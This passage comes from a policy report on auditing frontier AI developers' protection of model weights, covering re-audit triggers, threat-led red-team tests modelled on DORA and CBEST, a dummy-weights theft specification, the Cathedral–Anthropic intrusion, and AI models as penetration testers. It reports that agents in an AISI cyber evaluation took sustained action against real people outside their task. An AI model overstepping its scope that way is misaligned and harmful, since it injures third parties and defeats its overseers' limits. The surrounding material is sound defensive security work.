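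Adoption has been difficult. OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) records the first submissions to FedRAMP in 2022, a "fresh start" in 2024, a shutdown in 2025 and a hand-over to industry in 2026. FedRAMP then proposed requiring machine-readable packages, with OSCAL as the first approved format, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Signals Acceleration of Requirements for Machine-Readable Packages in the Rev5 Process*. But FedRAMP limited that proposal to Rev5, the path it is winding down.

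Any common format would probably be enough for a handful of AI developers. A correctly formatted file can still contain a false statement, so the auditor has to trace some entries back to the live system.

### What automated checks cannot see

An automated check compares a recorded setting with an expected one. It won't reveal that an engineer with approved access is selling secrets, that a manager approves requests without reading them, or that a technician has plugged in a cable that isn't listed in the inventory. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to feed the checker false readings.

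The auditor can measure part of this weakness by planting faults. Over a year, the auditor could plant 59 harmless misconfigurations, on random machines and dates, and count how many the checker reports. If it reports all 59, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the checker misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults of that kind. This doesn't test for faults that nobody thought to plant, so interviews, walks through the building and simulated attacks are still useful.

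### When to audit again

An audit result can go out of date overnight if the developer opens a new data centre. The auditor and developer should agree in advance which events require a fresh check:

| Event | What to check again | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new cluster that can hold weights | Outgoing links, the combined data limit, the machine list and physical access | Before any weights arrive |
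| A new model, including a small copy of an old one | Its place on the protected list, its copying time and who can read it | Before it leaves the training cluster |
| A change of cloud company or hardware supplier | Who operates each control, and the old supplier's accounts, keys and drives | Before the switch, and after the old contract ends |
| A new kind of credential for AI agents | What it opens, and whether it stops working when the session ends | Before the first use |
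| A break-in or a failed control | That control and any others that relied on it | As soon as the repair is finished |
| A change to an automated check | Whether it still catches planted faults | Before anyone relies on its results |

FedRAMP's pilot rules, *Significant Change Notifications*, exempted routine changes from notice and required a new assessment if the service moved to a different impact category. For "adaptive" changes, which fell in between, the rules called for notice within ten business days after the provider finished the change. That is too late for a new cluster, since a badly connected one could leak a model on its first day.

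Labels such as "adaptive" also let a developer choose whichever one is convenient. Triggers work better as plain facts, such as a new outgoing link or a new company with keys to the building. Developers may already have a suitable checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each move exposes the model to more people and systems, so it would be a natural time to check who can copy the weights.

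A trigger should usually lead to a partial audit. New switches in a data centre are no reason to interview the personnel department again. But small changes add up, so every result also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year for procedures and a week for machine settings. Similarly, applications to FedRAMP must show the service's status from a check the provider made within the previous seven days.

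The requirement that an auditor inspect a new site before weights are moved there needs an exception for emergencies. A developer that discovers an intruder in a cluster may have to move the weights immediately. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets providers make emergency changes first and complete the assessment afterwards. An AI developer's agreement should also set a deadline, in days, for that assessment, because otherwise the emergency site could become permanent without being audited.

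## Testing defences by simulated attack

An audit that checks safeguards one at a time can miss an attack that combines several failures. Suppose an auditor checks 100 controls and finds four failures. A former contractor can still open an internal wiki. One page of the wiki contains the password for a test machine. That machine can connect to a backup server it has no reason to use, and the backup server holds an old copy of the weights. The auditor might rate each failure as low severity, and the company could truthfully report that 96 per cent of its controls passed, even though an attacker could use the four failures together to get from the public internet to the weights.

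Real chains can be longer. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a five-step chain through which an ordinary user of a shared system could reach other users' work and data. An AI model found it for less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

An auditor who checks controls separately can also overcount the independent layers of security that RAND requires from SL3 upwards. If one administrator can switch off two safeguards, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account faces a single layer, even if the security plan lists two.

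### Penetration tests, red teams and joint exercises

In a *penetration test*, testers look for as many weaknesses as they can in a named system, usually over days or a few weeks, and produce a list of things to fix. The people who run the system generally know about the test.

A *red team* has a goal, such as reading a particular file, and may take any permitted route to it. The defenders don't know about the test, so it also shows whether they notice the attack. Red teams miss most weaknesses because they have little reason to keep looking once they find a route that works.

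In a joint exercise, often called a *purple team*, the attackers carry out one step, both sides check whether the monitoring detected it, and the defenders adjust the monitoring before the attackers try again. This is probably the quickest way to improve detection, but it can't measure how defenders would react to a surprise attack.

Sellers use these names loosely, so a contract should describe the work to be done. A threat-led test is a red-team exercise that imitates a named class of attacker. Financial regulators have written the most detailed rules for running one.

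### How financial regulators run a test

The Bank of England started CBEST, its scheme for testing defences by simulated attack, in 2014. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. A 2025 regulation under DORA sets out the details, and the European Central Bank has revised TIBER-EU to match.

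*Scoping* starts from the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as settling payments. The firm lists the systems behind each service, including those that suppliers run, and proposes *flags*, which are specific goals for the testers. A flag might be gaining the ability to approve a large payment, without approving one. The regulator has to accept the scope, so the firm can't leave out its weakest system.

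An outside company then gathers *threat intelligence*. It studies who would want to attack the bank, how those groups work and what they could learn about the bank from public sources. It turns the results into scenarios, of which DORA requires at least three. TIBER-EU also allows a forward-looking scenario using methods that nobody has seen yet, which would suit an AI developer worried about its own agents.

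Very few people know about the test. A small *control team* inside the firm manages it with test managers from the regulator. The control team can stop the test and can check whether an alarm comes from the testers or from a real intruder.

The *attack* takes place on live systems. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as a working staff account, so that they can test the defences further in. DORA's rules forbid testers to destroy equipment, change data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt critical services, go outside the test's scope or disclose the results without permission. The original TIBER-EU framework also ruled out bribing, blackmailing or threatening staff.

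Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders, and the attackers and defenders each write an account of it. They go through the two accounts together in a *replay*. If the defenders missed a step, they should establish whether the system failed to record it, recorded it without raising an alarm, or raised an alarm that somebody ignored, because each failure needs a different fix. DORA also requires a joint exercise at this stage.

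The firm then submits a summary and a *repair plan*, and the authority issues an *attestation* that the test followed the rules, so that regulators in other EU countries can accept the test. Like CBEST, the test has no pass mark, so a bank can receive the attestation even if the testers captured every flag.

| Stage | CBEST, typical length | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and scope | 4 to 6 weeks | Up to 6 months from the authority's notice |
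| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | No fixed length |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | About 4 weeks | Attackers' report within 4 weeks; defenders' report and replay within 10 |
| Summary and repair plan | Included above | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |
| Frequency | When the regulators ask | At least every 3 years, unless the authority changes the interval |

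In its published summaries of CBEST results, the Bank of England has repeatedly described ordinary weaknesses: unpatched or misconfigured systems, weak passwords, excessive access, too few barriers inside the network, monitoring that missed the testers, and staff the testers could fool. Even these large, closely supervised firms have such weaknesses, so an auditor should expect similar ones at an AI developer. The summaries can't show whether a firm is harder to attack after its test, because the firms tested change from year to year.

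### A specification for an AI developer

AI developers have no equivalent of the DORA rules. Gekker and colleagues put specifications for top-tier red-teaming among their ten most cost-effective priorities, though some of the group work for Irregular, which sells such tests. The illustrative specification below models the attacker on RAND's class OC3, whose operations are comparable to those of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million.

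| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | A 500 GB dummy file of random data, containing a code that only the auditor knows, stored under the same rules as real weights |
| Flags | Read the code; send 1 GB of the file to a machine outside the company; keep sending for seven days without anyone stopping it |
| Starting access | Four separate starts: no access; an ordinary employee's laptop and account; a researcher who can run the model but not copy it; an AI agent's session |
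| Time and budget | Ten testers, 16 weeks, up to $1 million |
| Who knows | The head of security, a lawyer, the head of operations, one contact at the cloud company, and the auditor |
| Forbidden actions | Opening real weights or customers' data; slowing or changing a training run; weakening a safeguard and leaving it weak; threatening or bribing anyone; entering a supplier's systems without its written consent |
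| Stopping rules | Stop if the testers gain access to real weights, a production system becomes unstable, or a real intruder appears; any member of the control team can order a stop at any hour |
| Records | Every tester works through a machine that logs each action to storage the auditor controls |
| Measures | Time to each flag, time to detection, time to containment, and every leg-up |

The dummy file is the size of a one-trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter. Engineers should name it like an ordinary checkpoint and occasionally load it in routine jobs. If nobody normally uses the file, any access to it will stand out, and the defenders will look better than they are.

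The testers have to stop when they gain access to the real weights. They report how they did it, and two members of the control team confirm that the access would have worked, so nobody needs to open the file to prove it. The auditor then records a failure.

Sending out 1 GB shows that a route exists, but not that an attacker could steal the whole model. Under the 1 Mbit/s limit in the worked procedure, sending 1 GB takes a little over two hours, while sending the whole file takes 46 days. The seven-day flag tests whether anyone would interrupt a slow theft. At that speed, the testers would send out about 15 per cent of the file in a week.

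*Time to detection* should run from the testers' first action on the network to the moment a member of staff opens an incident about it, so an alarm that nobody reads doesn't count. The auditor should compare it with the time to the flag. Suppose the testers read the file on day 9 and staff open an incident on day 12. If the outgoing limit works and the defenders cut off the transfer that day, a thief would have taken about 6 per cent of the weights.

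The auditor reports the results from each starting position separately, because a company that keeps outsiders out may still be unable to stop a researcher from copying the file.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 shows why the scope and the records matter. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was working under Anthropic's *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software but failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

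The companies agree that the agents then reached internal business systems, and Anthropic confirmed that this exposed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral says the agents also found meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and internal messages. Inc. Russia, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that some of those messages discussed Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic said the access was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems and did not extend to model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

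Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how the test was conducted and how important it was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's disclosure rules on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, required researchers to keep no data and to report any they came across by accident. The terms in October may have been different.

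Each company had something to gain from its own account, since Cathedral sells cyber security services to the US government and Anthropic was about to go public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He said Anthropic could have done better with its outside software suppliers.

A log that both sides trusted would have shortened the argument about undisclosed activity. A threat-led test would also have settled the suppliers' role in advance, since DORA requires financial firms to get the relevant suppliers to take part. In a bug bounty, by contrast, the researcher usually chooses the attack route and the company learns about it afterwards.

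Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is a good sign, but the statement doesn't establish how long the agents worked unnoticed. The agents didn't obtain the weights, but this is weak evidence that the weights were well protected, because neither TechRadar nor Inc. Russia reports whether the agents tried to get them.

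### When the attack fails

A successful attack proves that a route existed on that day, but a failed attack proves much less. After one failed campaign, the formula for a sample with no successes lets the auditor be 95 per cent confident only that the team's chance of success is below 95 per cent. After three, the limit falls to 63 per cent. Getting it below 20 per cent takes 14 failed campaigns. At one campaign a year, the company would have replaced its entire network several times before the last one.

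When testers fail, the auditor can learn more from their log than from the failure itself. If they reached the weight enclave and were stopped by the limit on outgoing data, the test produced evidence about that limit. But a test in which they spent 16 weeks stuck at the login page produced no evidence about the defences behind it. That risk is a good reason to use leg-ups and several starting positions.

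An auditor might fairly conclude that "this team found no route from these four starting positions in 16 weeks". Saying that "the weights are secure against OC3" is a stronger claim that depends on how closely the testers resembled an OC3 attacker.

### Why a commercial team can't stand in for a state

The test above involves 160 person-weeks of work. RAND compares an OC4 operation to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. That is 5,200 person-weeks, about 32 times as much work as the test. For OC5, 1,000 people working for three years would put in 156,000 person-weeks, nearly a thousand times as much as the test.

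A commercial testing team can match an intelligence service's labour more easily than its other advantages. An intelligence service may have a stock of software flaws unknown to anyone else. It can place a recruit in a company years before it needs one, order a supplier under its jurisdiction to help, or threaten an engineer's relatives. Nobody would want a commercial team to do these things, and it isn't allowed to.

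A commercial team can still start from the position that a state might reach. The control team can give the testers an administrator's account, so that they don't have to bribe an administrator, or control of one server, so that they don't need a secret flaw to get in. The testers then find out whether the remaining safeguards hold. This is worth doing at SL4 and above, but the control team can only grant advantages that somebody has thought of, and a commercial firm may not know what an intelligence service can currently do.

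### Government testers

Government testers may know and be able to use methods that they couldn't share with a private firm. They also don't need the developer to hire them again. Besides the mandatory regime with government testers, Mitch and colleagues outline a voluntary approach that would give developers wider access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. The voluntary approach could begin sooner because it needs no new regulator, but it would improve security only at the companies that took part.

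One objection to these tests is that the testers would finish with a detailed account of how to steal from the company, which would itself be worth stealing. Another is that an agency that spies on foreign networks may not want to reveal a flaw it is using elsewhere, so it might hold back its best methods or decline to explain how it got in. A developer with offices and staff in several countries may also be uneasy about giving one government's hackers access to its network.

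A written agreement could reduce some of these risks. The agency could promise to tell the developer about every weakness it used, keep its report at the developer's site, and not use the access for anything else, though the developer would have trouble checking the last promise. Even so, a government-led test is probably worth the risks at SL4 and above. The European arrangement is a sensible compromise for lower levels. A public authority approves the scope and supervises the test, and a private team usually carries out the attack.

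### AI models as testers

AI is making capable testers much cheaper. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI had deliberately built the network without a planned route in, so the models had to find their own. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

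Twelve successes out of twelve show, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed more than about 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the costs:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watching or responding, and one set of Windows defences was switched off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". In the next version of the network, attacks that start inside and outside it will be tested separately.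 The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

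Anyone who had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that every attack failed, but the next models got in every time. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An audit report should therefore name the model that carried out the attack, and the auditor should repeat the test when a much stronger one appears rather than wait three years.

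Repeating the test is affordable, since a zero-failure sample of 59 runs would cost about $10,000 for each starting position at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The runs could take place in parallel on a replica of the developer's network, but on the live network they would interfere with each other and flood the defenders with alarms. A reasonable plan is to run AI testers often on a replica and use a human-led team, with AI tools, for the yearly test on live systems.

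The low price also undermines the definitions of the attacker classes. In 2024 RAND described OC1, the weakest class, as one person with a few days and up to $1,000. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run costs less than $200. An amateur can't currently get the model without its safeguards, but the NCSC expects models of similar ability to become openly downloadable during 2027. A specification that gives the attacker's budget should also list the models the attacker can use.

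AI testers still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that model and GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on the "Hard" challenges was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A model working over a network also cannot bribe a guard or carry a drive out of the building. Paul Chichester of the NCSC, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, said government teams were using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, so state attackers are presumably getting the same help.

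AI testers can also attack the wrong target. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

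A list of forbidden actions in the agent's instructions is not enough, so the developer should also block every address outside the agreed scope at the network level, give the agent credentials that expire when the test ends, and have a person watching who can cut the connection. Before the test, the auditor should check that each of these works, using a harmless program that tries to leave the agreed scope.

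## Giving auditors access while keeping them independent

An auditor who has checked how a developer protects its weights knows where the copies are, who can open them and which safeguards failed, and a thief would want the same information. If the auditor also has an account on the developer's network, the thief could try to steal the account too.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as a case of accidental exposure.

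Security auditors can avoid that risk because they rarely need the weights. In a simulated attack, for example, the testers try to steal a dummy file. But auditors also learn how the defences work, so a firm that audits three developers holds information that an attacker could use to steal from all three.

### What each check needs

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, match the method of access to the damage a leak would do. Auditors could read an organisation chart through ordinary company systems, but they would examine technical material in a *clean room*, a closed workspace that prevents them from taking anything away. For a security audit, the same approach might look like this:

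| What the auditor needs | Least risky way to provide it | How the developer could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as the security plan and network drawings | A reading room at the developer's site | By leaving out an awkward document, so the auditor should ask for an index of all versions |
| Configuration exports, such as access lists | An administrator runs the auditor's query while the auditor watches | By querying the wrong system, so the auditor should confirm which machine is answering |
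| Logs | Searches in a clean room | By supplying an incomplete log, so the auditor should create a few known events first and look for them |
| Staff | Private interviews on site | By coaching people, so the auditor should choose whom to interview, at short notice |
| Live systems | An administrator acts on the auditor's instructions, or the auditor gets a temporary account that can reach only dummy data | By preparing the system in advance, so the auditor should choose the time |

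In the clean room that Gomez and colleagues describe, the auditor works on a virtual desktop in a separate part of the network. The developer disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditor does. To inspect the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Auditors don't need even that much access to a key, since it would be enough to see that an attempt to export it fails.

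Only the technical specialists on the audit team would enter the clean room, while generalists read policies elsewhere. This limits what any one person can leak. It also makes a chain of small failures easier to miss, since one auditor may know about a password on the wiki and another about a badly connected backup server. The lead auditor should therefore see every finding, even if nobody else does.

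Supervised sessions have a different drawback, which is that the employee sitting beside the auditor learns what the auditor is looking for and can warn colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The risk of a warning hardly matters when the auditor is reading a setting on an agreed date. For a surprise test, the supervisor should come from outside the team under audit, and that team should see the session log only after the auditor has recorded the result.

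Better technology may eventually reduce the need for supervision. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, a software framework that uses secure areas of AI chips to protect both sides' material during an evaluation. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems outside production.

The developer should also check the auditor. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the outsiders who get access and assessing their organisation's security beforehand. For an audit firm, that assessment should cover where it keeps its notes, since a thief may find the firm easier to break into than the developer.

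A developer may still refuse some requests. If it does so without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields. "Not determined" is still the more accurate verdict on the control itself, but the auditor should report the refusal beside it so that readers can distinguish a company that withheld its logs from one whose logs were unclear.

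### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. The framework's main tool is a matrix whose rows are eight kinds of access, from sending a model questions to working on the computers that run it. The columns are risks, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

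Most cells contain a rating. "High" means that this kind of access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Here is a small part of the matrix:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
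| Asking the model questions | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk in the bottom right entry high because access to infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. For example, a developer might give an auditor an account on its model servers for a two-week test and forget to close it. Six months later, somebody could steal the auditor's password and log in.

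They then list controls for each risk and who is responsible for them. To keep access from outlasting its purpose, the developer should issue credentials that expire automatically. The developer and the outsider share responsibility for setting an end date in the contract, completing a departure checklist and searching for dormant accounts. This is the leaver rule applied to the auditor, and it needs the same kind of test. The day after the audit ends, the auditor should try to log in while an employee watches, and the attempt should fail. The developer should also look for keys or scheduled jobs that the auditor's account created.

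The entry directly above seems wrong, or at least incomplete. An outsider who kept permission to read the weights could copy the next version of the model as well as the current one, so "not applicable" is hard to justify. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them. (Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get.)

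The matrix was written for people who test models, and it has no rows for alarm thresholds or the results of past simulated attacks, which a security auditor would read often. A developer could add them using the same definitions. Past attack results should probably be rated "high" for model theft until the developer has fixed the weaknesses, and "medium" after that.

### Four levels of assurance

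The matrix helps a developer decide how to provide access, but a reader of the audit report needs to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
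| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside models, sampled logs, security documents, incident records, interviews | Negligence, differences between policy and practice, basic security failures | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
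| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

The most important difference between the levels is how far the auditor guards against deception by the company. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they didn't sample resemble the ones they did. An AAL-3 auditor would catch most deception, though not a sophisticated scheme that compromised the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company that exploits every opportunity to cheat.

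Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Even a well-run AAL-1 audit would reveal very little about who can read the weights, because it focuses on one system and its capabilities. A signatory of the White House Accord could hire an auditor for three weeks of this work and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

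The levels are also awkward to apply to security work. Unannounced building inspections appear only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible at the time. Yet a conventional security auditor can walk around a weight enclave and trace its cables in a few days. A security report should therefore state what access the auditor had for each control, and use the AAL only to describe how much the overall verdict depends on trusting the company.

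Brundage and colleagues also describe gaps in outside assessments of AI companies at the start of 2026. Most assessors could only send questions to a model, and rarely for more than a few weeks. Companies then changed their models without a fresh assessment. Contracts were confidential, participation was voluntary, and assessors relied on the company's goodwill for access to the next model. Some leading developers did hire conventional security auditors, but protections specific to model weights received much less outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture.

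Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies or want to, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. The paper does acknowledge the limits of the field's existing work, counting METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

### The developer's own auditors

An internal audit team works for the developer but reports to the board, so that the managers it checks can't suppress its findings. Because its members work inside the company's security perimeter, they can examine logs and incident records without sending them outside it.

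Internal auditors could do much of the preparation for an outside audit. They could compile the lists of accounts and machines, compare them with other sources, run the routine checks every month and follow up on repairs. The outside auditors could then focus on surprise tests and on anything the internal team found hard to judge. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative yearly plan in which internal auditors spend 80 days reviewing the company's ability to respond to incidents. They would read the procedures and incident logs, interview the response team, study the results of practice exercises and examine the tools for containing incidents.

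The developer can staff this function with employees, outsource it, or *co-source* it by having a permanent head of audit bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing best balances independence, skill and secrecy. Employees could handle the most sensitive records, and the specialists could work from answers the employees had validated. METR's review of the Anthropic report worked somewhat like this, since METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

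That protects secrets, but the outsiders end up vouching for evidence they haven't seen. How far they rely on such evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose the internal team has read the written reasons for 800 grants of access and judged each one. An outside auditor could pick 59 at random and judge them without knowing the internal verdicts. If the two agree every time, the outside auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they would disagree on fewer than 5 per cent of the 800. This would be enough for checking the quality of written reasons. The outside auditor should repeat the whole check for the list of accounts that can read the weights, because one error there could be disastrous.

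Internal auditors may also have to judge their own work. A security engineer who moves to the audit team will know where to look, but shouldn't audit a system they helped build until a cooling-off period has passed. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

### Who pays and who chooses

Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both contracts over a critical audit, and some of the consulting meant it was auditing work it had helped design.

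The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned firms that audit US public companies from selling those companies certain other services, including the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audit. The ban covers only financial audits, but AI developers could write the same rule into their contracts. A firm that designed an enclave for model weights shouldn't audit it, and a firm that supplies specialists for the internal audit team shouldn't also be the outside auditor. This would exclude some obvious candidates, because security firms often sell both testing and advice on what to fix. A workable rule is to let the auditor explain how a control failed but not design its replacement.

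The Act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, so that the managers under audit don't control the contract. AI developers could give the same job to the board committee that the Accord already asks them to appoint. This would help, although the directors would still have a duty to a company that a bad report could harm.

Auditors would be more independent still if someone other than the company paid them. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, large customers, funds run by a regulator and levies on the industry as possible sources of payment. They hoped for progress by the end of 2026 but found too little evidence to recommend one arrangement. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has a good reason to want an accurate audit. That reason is weaker if the policy excludes attacks by foreign states, or if most of the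 harm from a stolen model falls on people who can't claim.

A levy combined with an outside body that assigns auditors looks more promising for security. At the paper's rough minimum of $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost $6 million, which is cheap by the industry's standards.

Even without advisory work, an auditor can depend too heavily on one client. Accounting rules often raise a concern when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. At 10 per cent, a firm that charged one developer $1 million would need at least $10 million in total fees. A small specialist might fail this test despite knowing far more about AI than a large accounting firm that would pass easily. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason.

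### Rotation and editing

Familiarity can make an auditor lenient even without a financial conflict of interest. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after at most seven. For AI developers, regularly replacing the lead auditor would be better than replacing the whole firm, because each new firm adds another group of people who know the developer's defences.

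The company needs some say in the report because auditors make mistakes and details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, with its responses on record. If the two sides still disagreed, they could go to arbitration.

The auditor should also control the wording of the public version. Suppose a draft reports that testers reached a backup server through a named machine. The developer could fairly ask the auditor to remove the machine's name, but not the fact that the testers reached the server. The board should receive the full text. Someone outside the company should read both versions and confirm that the cuts were reasonable, as METR did for a developer's report on its models.

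### The Accord's auditor clause

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work.

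Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain customers if developers had to hire accredited firms. But the criticism is accurate, and it matches the National Law Review's reading.

To answer Desai's questions, a signatory that hires an auditor should disclose the firm's name, who chose it, what else it sells to the signatory, and whether the audit covers the protection of the weights.

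A practical objection to strict independence rules is that few people have the skills to audit frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would be auditing, and excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

This argument is stronger for model tests than for security, which has many more experienced auditors and penetration testers. They would still need help with safeguards that exist only at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise: the lead auditor should own no shares in the company, but a recent employee could work under the lead on a narrow technical task after disclosing any shares they hold. For example, an engineer who left the developer last year could explain how its weight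 enclave works but wouldn't decide whether it passes the audit.

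## Grading findings and checking that the audit works

After the last test, the auditor has a long list of determination statements, each with a result. The board needs to learn from this list what to fix first, and outsiders need to know how far to trust it.

As in the worked procedure, a single false statement means the requirement is *not met*. If the verdict is *not determined*, the auditor should give the reason, because the right response depends on it. If the test went wrong, the auditor repeats it. If the developer withheld evidence, the board can order its release. If nobody knows how to test the requirement, more auditing won't help, and the developer may need a different safeguard.

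It is better to fail a company as long as any critical finding is open, whatever else it passed, than to combine its results into an average score, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the company's defences would stop 99 per cent of theft attempts using stolen passwords, 99 per cent using a bribed technician, and 20 per cent using a forgotten backup server. The average is 73 per cent, but a thief who finds the backup server will succeed four times in five.

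### Severity, deadlines and leftover risk

An auditor can grade a finding by what an attacker could get and how many other safeguards are still in the way. Here is an illustrative scale:

| What the attacker could get | No other safeguard | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usable copy of protected weights | Critical | High | Medium |
| Unpublished research, or the means to weaken a safeguard | High | Medium | Low |
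| Ordinary business records | Medium | Low | Low |

A safeguard should count only if the auditor has tested it against the same attacker and it wouldn't fail for the same reason.

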